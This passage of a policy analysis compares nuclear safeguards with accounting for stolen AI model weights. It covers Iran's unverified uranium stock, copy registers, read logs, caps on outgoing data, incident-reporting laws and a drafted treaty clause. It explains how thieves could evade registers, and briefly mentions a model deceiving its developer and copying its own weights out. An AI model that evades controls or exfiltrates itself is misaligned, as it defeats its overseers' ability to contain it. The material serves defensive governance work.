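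Politics may also have helped. Without an agreed definition of non-compliance, the Board can treat a friendly government more gently than an unfriendly one and give technical reasons for both decisions.

### Iran's uranium since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States attacked three of them on 22 June, and the bombing ended two days later. Inspectors stopped work when the bombing began and have not seen Iran's most sensitive uranium since.

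The IAEA estimates that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, in the form of uranium hexafluoride. Its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. Divided by the significant quantity of 25 kg, that makes

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

or material for about ten bombs, if Iran enriched it further.

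On the day the bombing started, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Those measures could have included moving its uranium. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025), the Director General replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of material from a safeguarded facility to another place.

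On 15 August the IAEA asked Iran for special reports on the high and low enriched uranium at the damaged facilities, although no one had reported a theft. It made the request under Article 68 of Iran's agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 68 of the model. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium* explains that Iran must submit such a report after events like attacks or earthquakes, giving the location and status of the material.

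The day before, Iran had instead proposed a new arrangement under which it would report on the damaged sites within a month of the two sides finalising the terms, and then negotiate cooperation there. In September both sides signed an agreement in Cairo, in which Iran promised the report "at the earliest possible time". By the time of the IAEA's November 2025 report, which has the same title, Iran had let inspectors into several undamaged facilities but had not supplied the promised report. On 20 November, when the Board passed another resolution, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

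Iran still sent no report in the following months. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" given the attacks and continuing threats. That month the agency also told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The traffic could mean that Iran was moving the uranium, repairing the entrance or protecting it against another raid. The agency asked to inspect the complex, and Iran answered that the complex had been attacked illegally. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February.

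The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) says that the agency could provide no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's uranium stockpile. News reports call the uranium "unaccounted for", but the IAEA cannot calculate a figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) because Iran has not provided a physical inventory for the end of the period. The missing amount could be anything from zero to the full 440.9 kg. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says that the uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the first strikes.

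### Whether Iran's reasons hold up

A truthful special report would tell the IAEA where the uranium is, and Iran has reason to fear that the information would leak to its enemies. When the agency circulated a confidential report on Iran on 13 November 2026, Reuters and the Associated Press both quoted it the same day. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran had also complained to the agency about an American reward of up to 20 million dollars for information on its nuclear programme. The CPPNM lets a state withhold information that would endanger its security, but the IAEA maintains that Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances.

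Fear of bombing explains Iran's silence about locations better than its silence about everything else. The day before the war, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. The IAEA offered to examine the plant's design documents at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, which would not have required anyone to enter a damaged site. Iran did not take up the offer. By November 2026, the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

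None of this proves diversion. A state that had moved its uranium to a safer store to keep as a bargaining chip would behave in much the same way as one starting to build a bomb. The Director General has said that having enough material for ten bombs doesn't mean that Iran has one.

### What the Board did about it

On 10 June 2026, without waiting for proof of diversion, the Board passed a resolution by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), closely follows paragraphs 18 and 19. It repeated that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, which is the finding that paragraph 19 requires. It then used the wording of paragraph 18, calling it "essential and urgent" for Iran to provide complete information on its nuclear material and the access needed to check it.

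Carlson thinks the Board must report a state to the Security Council once it has found non-compliance, but the Board waited 15 months to report Iran. In a joint statement to the Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States listed the meetings at which it had put off the report to give Iran time, and concluded that more time was unlikely to change anything. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to make the report.

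ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) traces the referral to the June 2025 finding of non-compliance, which came from an older investigation into uranium particles at undeclared sites rather than from the missing stock. But The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the Board also sent the Council its June 2026 resolution on the declared uranium. Because of the 2025 finding, Iran was already in formal non-compliance when inspectors lost track of the stock, which made the Board's task easier than it would be with a state that had a clean record.

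The Security Council is unlikely to do much with the report. Russia and China voted against the referral, and both can veto any measure. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes their joint statement with Iran that the decision "lacks a legal basis". After the Board's previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. Those sanctions came back into force in 2025, so the Council had already applied much of the pressure it could before the new report arrived.

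In November 2026 Iran repeated that it could not discuss inspections while under threat of attack, and said it remained committed to its obligations once conditions allowed. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant. On 19 November the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and again asked it to let inspectors in (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but seventeen months after its inspectors lost sight of Iran's stock, it could not tell whether the uranium was under rubble, in a new store or being made into a weapon.

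## Can copies of model weights be counted as nuclear material is?

If a company holds ten registered copies of a declared model and a thief duplicates one, an inspector will still find ten, matching the company's records. If a thief takes one of ten drums of plutonium, the inspector will find nine. Material unaccounted for (MUF) can reveal a theft only if the theft reduces the stock, and copying weights does not.

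Recovering stolen weights also achieves less than recovering stolen nuclear material. If police find a stolen drum of nuclear material, they can weigh it, confirm that nothing is missing and return it to the store, which ends the danger. Seizing a drive with stolen weights may provide good evidence, and a very quick seizure might even stop the file from spreading, but nobody could be sure that the thief hadn't already copied it. Nor can the company change weights that a thief already has, the way it could change a stolen password.

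An accounting system for weights therefore has to count something that a theft changes. It could track the copies the holder has authorised, each time someone reads the file, or the data that leaves the site.

### A register of authorised copies

A copy register would record every authorised copy of a set of weights, along with its location, holder and history. The closest existing equivalent is a company's private list. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, calls for "accountability over all copies" of a model's unreleased weights. Developers who sign must keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where they store the weights, and must set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage.

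The list stays inside the company, and no inspector compares it with what is on the servers. According to the European Commission, the chapter is also relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 of them.

A treaty could turn such a list into a balance, on the pattern of the nuclear one. In a hypothetical year, a company starts with ten copies, makes six, deletes four and sends one to a customer:

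expected copies = 10 + 6 − 4 − 1 = 11

If 11 copies are authorised and inspectors find 10, one is missing, perhaps because someone has walked off with a drive. If they find 12, someone has made an unauthorised copy and left it where inspectors could find it. Either result needs an explanation, as it would at a nuclear store with numbered drums, because counting files involves no measurement error. But inspectors would still find 11 if a thief had made another copy and sent it abroad over the internet.

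The entry for deleted copies is easy to abuse. The company could report four deletions, carry out three and move the fourth copy to a weapons laboratory. Inspectors would again find 11 copies. The false deletion record would hide the move, just as a false accounting entry can hide stolen plutonium. Inspectors could insist on watching the company shred the drive, but they wouldn't learn whether someone had copied it the day before.

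*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the IAEA's distinction between checking that a state's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. Inspectors could check that a register of copies is correct by visiting each listed place and calculating the file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one number in the file changes. To check that the register is complete, they would have to show that no other copy exists anywhere. Even a search of a thousand servers couldn't prove this, because a single unlisted copy elsewhere would make the register incomplete. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, lists the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the obstacles to verification.

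### What the register would miss

Even an honest company might not know how many copies it has. RAND's description of security level 2 allows for "multiple untracked copies" on a company's internal network, for example because researchers have copied the weights to another server to work with them. The company must then either prevent copies that break its security rules or search for them regularly. The speaker in *Security* estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing level 2. If that is right, many of them would have to search their own networks before they could sign a first declaration.

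Nuclear accounting starts from a measured stock, whereas a register of model copies starts from whatever the holder declares, so it would miss any undeclared copy made before registration. Developers also save the model at intervals during training so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. A version saved a few days before the end of training has a different hash from the finished model but may be almost as capable. A treaty that covered only the final file would not restrict the transfer of these earlier versions.

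It is also unclear what counts as one copy. Storage systems often keep several duplicates of a file in case a disk fails, and backup software makes more on a schedule. To serve customers, a company loads the weights into the memory of many groups of servers, and the number rises and falls with demand. The register would probably have to count only stored files and treat loading into memory as a use. This distinction is consistent with the EU code, under which companies should keep stored weights encrypted and decrypt them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

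Compressing a model by rounding its weights changes the file's hash completely, so an inspector who searches a server for the registered hash will not find the compressed copy, although it may work almost as well as the original. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that common tools already run compressed versions of published models on consumer hardware. Most of those models are far smaller than frontier models, but rounding works the same way on both.

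A thief can also copy a model in parts, because companies usually store a large model as dozens of smaller files. Someone who copies one of 50 files each week has the whole model within a year without ever copying it all at once, much as a state might take a little plutonium every month. A rule that treats each file as a registered item would catch this in principle, but the register would be 50 times as long.

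Insiders can defeat the register more directly, because some have permission to make copies and others maintain the list. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that level 2 should withstand, but calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The problem is worse under a treaty, because if the government wants the secret copy, the people who keep the register may be acting on its orders.

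### Counting how often someone reads the file

Copying weights from storage requires reading them, and the storage system can record the read, so it is better to count reads than copies. Even RAND's lowest security level requires a log of which account accessed the weights and when. Level 2 requires logs that staff can add to but not edit, and level 4 protects the logs in hardware.

A company could match each read in these records to a known reason for reading the file. Suppose that in one month the storage system logs 1,240 complete reads. The company matches 1,205 of them to servers starting up, 30 to backups and three to approved research jobs. The remaining two may be an engineer's forgotten test, but the expected number of unexplained reads is zero, so someone has to investigate them.

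This balance can reveal a theft that leaves every registered copy in place. It misses a thief who takes the weights from the memory of a running server, because that bypasses the storage system. It also misses an employee with an approved job who reads the file once and sends it to two places, because the log shows a single legitimate read.

The value of the log also depends on who keeps it. A government that has told a company to hand over a copy can also tell it to leave that copy out of the log. The IAEA addresses this problem at nuclear plants by installing its own seals and cameras. The equivalent for weights would be records from monitored enclaves, which are closed computing areas where the agency's own equipment logs each use. Without something like that, an inspector would be checking the operator's records only against other records the operator kept.

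### Counting the data that leaves

A thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out of the building. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. If the site limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, sending the same file takes 1,000 days.

| Form of the model | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day |
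|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 2,000 days |
| One byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 1,000 days |
| Half a byte per parameter | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 500 days |

Compression helps the thief, but a thief who needs 500 days still gets a model well over a year old. The cap also gives the company all that time to notice the theft. RAND's level 4 includes output limits enforced by hardware, and the EU code names output rate limiting as one way to make theft through a company's own interfaces harder.

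At about four bytes per token, one gigabyte of text is 250 million tokens, more than a thousand researchers could read in a day. A closed research site could therefore work under a cap of one gigabyte a day, but a public service would need a much higher one. If a service sends its customers 400 gigabytes of answers a day, the operator might set the cap at 500 to allow for busy days. A thief could then use the spare 100 gigabytes a day to copy out the terabyte of weights in ten days.

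The operator can do better by comparing the outgoing data with the logged answers. If it can match 99% of the 400 gigabytes to answers that customers requested, four gigabytes a day remain unexplained. A thief who stays within that amount would need 250 days to take the terabyte. The unexplained amount corresponds to measurement uncertainty in a nuclear balance, and it likewise grows with the size of the operation. At a service 25 times as large, with the same 1% unexplained, the theft would again take ten days.

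A careful thief would hide pieces of the weights inside answers that look legitimate, so that the bytes sent match the log with no remainder. *If you can't trust then verify*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong for checking compliance with an AI treaty, describes a possible remedy. The operator passes the original input and the weights to a secure audit area inside the data centre, where computers run the calculation again and compare the hash of the result with the hash of what was sent. The hashes would not match if the answer had something hidden in it. This requires the operator to record every random choice the model made, and auditors could repeat only a sample of the calculations.

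RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter kind of site, designed for level 5, in which data diodes let information through in only one direction and strict partitions separate the parts of the system. RAND thinks operators could build such sites now with proven technology. Because the sites have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general commercial use. Some of the easiest sites to monitor would therefore be ones that a government is least willing to open to foreigners.

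Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring what leaves a site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors watched every truck that left a Soviet missile plant to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). An agency enforcing a data cap would likewise need its own people on site, because an operator who controls the cap can lift it for an hour.

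The inspectors at the gate had an easier job because a missile is too large to hide. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so a person could carry a model out despite a cap on network traffic. An agency that wants to count outgoing data therefore has to check what people carry as well as what crosses the network. RAND's level 4 bans devices near the weights, and guards would have to search everyone who enters or leaves.

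### The nuclear terms and their nearest equivalents

| Nuclear term | Nearest equivalent for weights | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One stored copy, identified by its hash and location | A thief can take it and leave it in place |
| Material balance area | A computing site with monitored exits | Software constantly makes and deletes copies inside it |
| Material unaccounted for | Unexplained reads or unexplained outgoing data | There is no equivalent for the number of copies in the world |
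| Significant quantity | One complete, usable copy | A second copy adds nothing that the thief could not make |
| Conversion time | The time needed to put stolen weights to use | It can be shorter than any interval between inspections |
| Seal | Encryption with the key locked in hardware, or a log that nobody can edit | An intact seal does not show that no other copy exists |
| Trace of material | None | A copied file sheds no particles for inspectors to find |

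Thieves can collect a significant quantity of plutonium in eight thefts of 1 kg, but a significant quantity of model weights is always one complete copy. Deciding which models should count is harder. In a 2024 policy brief, the Peace Research Center Prague warned that a significant quantity measured in computing power would keep changing. Falling prices support the warning. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and the designer's skill, so the IAEA has been able to keep the same figure for decades. An AI agency would have to revise its list of covered models every year or so.

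The IAEA's conversion times assume that a state has its workshops ready, so the equivalent for AI assumes that it has its computers ready. The adaptation run for the invented model in the opening section took 6 × 10²¹ operations. A thousand AI chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish it in

6 × 10²¹ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 15,000 seconds

or a little over four hours. Removing a model's safeguards can be quicker still. Gomes reports a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples are enough, in a matter of minutes.

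Even plutonium metal takes a week or more to convert. Visits could not be frequent enough to catch something that takes four hours, so monitoring equipment would have to run all the time. But a real military system would need to be tested and connected to sensors or weapons, which could take months. Brundage writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that a dangerous change to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds, or that the most dangerous activities might take months. He thinks nobody knows yet.

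Encryption is stronger than a nuclear seal in one way, because a thief who copies an encrypted file can't use it if the key never leaves a protected chip. But the company has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and it controls the chips that do so. Even if inspectors confirm that one file is still encrypted, there may be other copies elsewhere, whereas the plutonium in a sealed drum can't be in two places.

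### What an inventory would list

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of IAEA methods with AI. It covers 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. Krawec looked for an equivalent of each tool in model development and in computing power, but didn't try to count weights. She then assessed how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it needed cooperation between states, who would want it, and whether anyone could set it up within about a year.

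One of the 24 tools is the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility. Krawec's equivalent is a hardware inventory report, in which a company lists the chips, processors, memory, storage units, networking equipment and cooling systems at a data centre. This is a sensible choice for chips, since a stolen chip is missing from its rack. The report would also show that a storage drive had been stolen, but not that someone had copied its contents or which models the chips were running.

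She discusses three of the tools at length and rates them as follows:

| IAEA tool | Krawec's equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | A public database of news, papers, company announcements and leaks about AI models | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish more than they have to, such as incident reports and audit results | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | Hardware inventory report | Low |

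The ratings depend on whose agreement each proposal needs. Independent researchers could build the database without asking any state or company. Voluntary reporting depends on developers' goodwill. The hardware report gets a low rating because it requires a central body with the power to demand it, and no such body exists. Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound, and a treaty that created such a body would remove her main objection. Weights would still be difficult to count, because that difficulty comes from the nature of files.

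Even hardware is hard to track. Gomes describes a smuggling network, broken up by the US Department of Justice, that used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced chips in about eight months. A government can still discover that a shipment of chips never reached its buyer, but it has no comparable way to discover that a file has reached someone else.

Krawec explains that the IAEA's system works because the agency compares what the state reports, what its inspectors collect and what it learns from other sources, so a false statement in one has to fit the other two. This cross-checking is more useful for weights than the inventory itself. A register of copies would be weak evidence alone but stronger alongside logs of read access, counts of outgoing data and a database of reported leaks, since someone hiding a copy would have to make all of them agree.

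She also proposes that companies send hardware reports to the agency privately, as states do with their nuclear declarations. A register of copies would need even more protection, because a foreign intelligence service that obtained it would learn where every copy was and who looked after it.

### The case against the comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the strongest case against treating model weights like nuclear material in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Anyone who wants a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make. They see the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. In their view, AI has no such input. Computing power comes closest, but smugglers already move chips, competitors will learn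 to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Trained models are software, which companies have an incentive to distribute.

Careful accounting of model weights may therefore protect very little. If an army can download a free model that does nearly as well as the declared one, it has no need to steal anything, and a state that loses a copy has lost only a small lead. Parties to a treaty could spend a great deal on tracking files that lose their value within a year or two.

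Other critics add that there is nothing to measure. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that inspectors can find tiny traces of nuclear material, but AI is intangible, which makes it difficult if not impossible to control. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* gives the same reason for doubting that safeguards could work for AI. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, also raises a political obstacle. States built nuclear safeguards because they agreed on what the danger was and believed it was real, and he saw no such agreement about how AI might cause a catastrophe.

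*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a newer version of the argument. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect, but judging what an AI model can do takes comparable skill. An "IAEA for AI" would then copy the institution without the measurements that make it work. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits what models can do, but it matters less for a rule about theft. Establishing whether a file was taken doesn't require judging the model's abilities, though deciding which models the rule covers would.

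The argument from excludability, as Horowitz and Kahn call it, is harder to answer. Its strength depends on how far the declared model is ahead of freely available ones. If the lead is a few months, Horowitz and Kahn are probably right that accounting isn't worth the trouble. But if a model is so capable that its developer refuses to release it, a stolen copy may be the only way for an outsider to get those abilities soon, so keeping track of the few authorised copies makes more sense.

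Brundage, who defends the comparison, has this smaller group in mind. He wants inspectors at the largest data centres to make sure chips don't go missing and nobody sneaks weights out on thumb drives. Developers have invested billions of dollars in each of the ten most capable models, so he thinks keeping track of them may be very feasible. He expects it to be much harder for the top 100, and harder still for the top 1,000.

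Another, more modest reply to the critics is that a duty to report requires much less than a full account. A state that owes the IAEA a special report doesn't have to calculate MUF first, and the agency asked Iran for such reports when the agency could not draw up a material balance at all. The duty to warn other states of a theft doesn't depend on a discrepancy in the accounts either.

A treaty on weights could use triggers of the same kind. It would oblige a state to report a missing drive, an unregistered copy, or an unexplained read of the weights or burst of outgoing data, even though none of these proves a theft. A company with good logs can notice all these events without knowing how many copies exist in the world. The critics' arguments about scarcity and measurement do not rule out such a duty.

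The reply has a limit, however, because a state can hide the theft of a model, or make a secret copy for its own army, while every registered copy stays in place. The agency would have no way to notice that a report was missing unless it had its own equipment at the exits and on the storage system. By contrast, a state that loses plutonium from a store of numbered drums has a reason to report the loss before inspectors arrive, because it knows they may count the drums.

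## Who must be told today when weights are stolen, and what could a treaty add?

If someone stole a frontier model's weights from a Californian company and nobody got hurt, the state's AI safety law would not require the company to report the theft. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, would not require it either. A company that follows the European Union's voluntary code would have to tell regulators, and one listed in the United States might have to tell investors. None of these rules resembles the duty in nuclear law to warn other states.

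### When a theft counts as an incident under state law

California's SB 53 requires developers to report every "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the law, unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A theft that causes neither is not an incident under this definition, however dangerous the stolen model is.

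According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Both deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, so a theft that hasn't yet injured anyone triggers neither, even if it puts people in imminent danger.

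New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same injury test and a shorter deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it has. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

New York's law also covers a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This provision doesn't require an injury. A developer might therefore have to report that a model deceived it and copied its own weights to an outside server, but not that a foreign intelligence service stole the same weights.

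Neither definition mentions military copies. Both laws exclude lawful federal government activity from "catastrophic risk", but the trigger for reporting stolen weights doesn't use that term. It does require the access to be "unauthorized", so a company that hands over its weights at a federal agency's lawful request has nothing to report.

New York nearly had a stricter rule. An earlier print of the bill on the New York State Senate website covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but no one had to have been harmed yet. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 still had this wording, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

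The governor signed the bill that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment added the injury test. It also set the maximum penalty at 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, down from 10 million and 30 million in the earlier print. A legislature has therefore already passed a duty to report stolen weights even if no one has been hurt, though the amendment removed it.

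In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. Developers there will have 72 hours to tell the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the trigger as "certain" unauthorised access to weights, which suggests a limit like California's.

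Law firms give different dates for the Illinois rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the main duties, including incident reports, from 1 January 2028. Both could be right if the duties start after the law takes effect. On either date, the rules are not yet binding in December 2026.

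### Regulators in Europe, investors in America

The EU's code of practice comes closest to a duty to report theft itself. Companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadline as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaking in and copying a frontier model's weights is a serious breach on any ordinary reading, whether or not it injures anyone. The term less clearly covers an employee who walks out with the weights on a drive.

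Signing the Code of Practice is optional. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules on such models only in August 2026. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government's own military version of a model would probably fall outside it.

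US securities rules require listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days, as Tech Jacks Solutions notes. The period starts when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would care about it. It would be hard to call the copying of a model immaterial if the model was the company's main asset and a competitor now had it, though the company might argue that it still has the model and all its customers. The Attorney General can postpone the disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

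| Rule | Does theft alone trigger it? | Deadline | Recipient | Military or security exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | No, someone must die or suffer injury | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Lawful federal activity is not a catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, same test | 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Same as California |
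| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office | The AI Act excludes purely military and security systems |
| US securities rules (in force) | Yes, if it is material | 4 business days from that decision | The public | The Attorney General can delay disclosure |

Congress has not replaced the state rules. The country still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, although the White House wants the states to stop writing their own AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block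 unsafe models*, 2026).

Regulators in California and New York may accept a federal reporting rule in place of their state's own if it is at least roughly as strict. New York would then ask for a copy of each report at the same time as it goes to the federal authorities. A treaty could similarly let a government with a strict enough domestic rule forward the company's report instead of asking the company to write another.

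### What treaty proposals provide for lost weights

None of the fifteen articles in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires anyone to report stolen or leaked weights. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence. It would control training and chips to stop anyone from building an AI capable of destroying humanity. States would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of a finished model that uses more than 10²³. They would report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to a new international agency before it started.

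The draft's rules for chips are much stricter than any it has for weights. States would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction.

The draft relies on the fact that a thief who has the weights still needs chips to use them. But its limits leave room for a military adaptation. The adaptation run for the invented model in the opening section took 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level at which states would have to report anything. Sixteen H100s could stay outside the declared facilities, and at the speed assumed earlier for AI chips they would finish the run in

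6 × 10²¹ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 940,000 seconds

or about 11 days. Engineers would have to economise on memory to train so large a model on 16 chips, for instance by adjusting only a small set of added weights. That is a common technique, so the chip rules alone would not stop someone with a stolen copy.

The draft would also create more copies that could be stolen. When a state reports a training run, the agency may ask for saved versions of the model, including the final one. The agency would have to maintain "robust security practices", but it would have no duty to tell anyone if it lost a copy.

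The draft has other provisions that could support a reporting rule. It protects whistleblowers who disclose false declarations or evasion of verification, and offers them and their families asylum. If one state raises a concern about another, the second state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. A majority of the agency's 15-member council can order an inspection, and the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But all this depends on someone else becoming suspicious, so a state that lost weights could wait to be asked. The draft already requires states to report a forbidden training run if they discover one, and a similar sentence about lost weights would fill much of the gap.

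*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the NPT. States without certified rules for frontier AI could not import advanced chips. To guard against theft, Belfield wants companies to tell their government how they protect weights, with standards that become stricter as models improve.

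His plan groups companies' duties under four headings: notice before a large training run, information about security, reports on large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and safety test results. None of these covers notice after a theft. The first steps towards his chip agreement are unique identifiers, a registry, custody records and random audits, all for chips. Both plans concentrate on hardware. That makes sense for detecting large training runs, but it leaves open what a government should do on the day it learns that model weights have been stolen.

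### A model clause

The following clause is a worked design, and no state has proposed it.

1. A state shall notify the agency when there is reason to believe that someone has obtained declared weights without permission, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone has come to harm. The duty also covers versions saved late in training, and files made from declared weights by compression or further training.
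2. A state shall always give notice of a missing storage device, a copy absent from the copy register, a public posting, or a model that moves its own weights. It shall also report a complete read of the weights that remains unexplained after 72 hours, and an intrusion or failure that disables the controls or logs protecting the weights. At closed research sites, it shall report unexplained outgoing data that adds up to a tenth of the file.
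3. The company shall tell its government within 24 hours, and the government shall tell the agency within 72 hours of the company's first having reason to believe. A full report shall follow within 30 days, with monthly updates until the agency closes the case.
4. The first notice shall identify the model and, if known, the copy. It shall give the date, explain briefly what happened, and state whether the file was encrypted and whether the key is safe. The full report shall add the preserved logs, the people and accounts with access, and the steps taken.
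5. The agency shall warn all parties within 24 hours. It shall leave out how the intruder got in and where other copies are. It may delay the warning by up to 14 days if the state shows that an earlier one would help the thief.
6. These duties apply to copies in military hands, but the state may withhold the location, the unit and the use.
7. A state that reports on time and cooperates shall face no penalty for having failed to protect the file.

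The agency would have the same duties for any copy it held itself.

### Which weights and which events

California's injury test, under which a theft must be reported only if it leads to injury, would defeat the purpose of a treaty, because other countries want the warning before the stolen model hurts anyone. The model safeguards agreement for nuclear material is a precedent for earlier reporting, since it requires a special report even when a loss is only possible. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 is another.

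The clause has to cover altered files. Compressing the weights changes every hash, so if the rule covered only the registered file, a state could argue that the thieves took something else. The clause therefore treats a file made from declared weights as a form of those weights. The test for a frontier model in New York's law similarly adds the computation for fine-tuning to that for the original training. A distilled model would count only if a state had declared it separately, because nobody has taken the original file. The earlier New York print, however, treated models distilled from a large frontier model as frontier models themselves.

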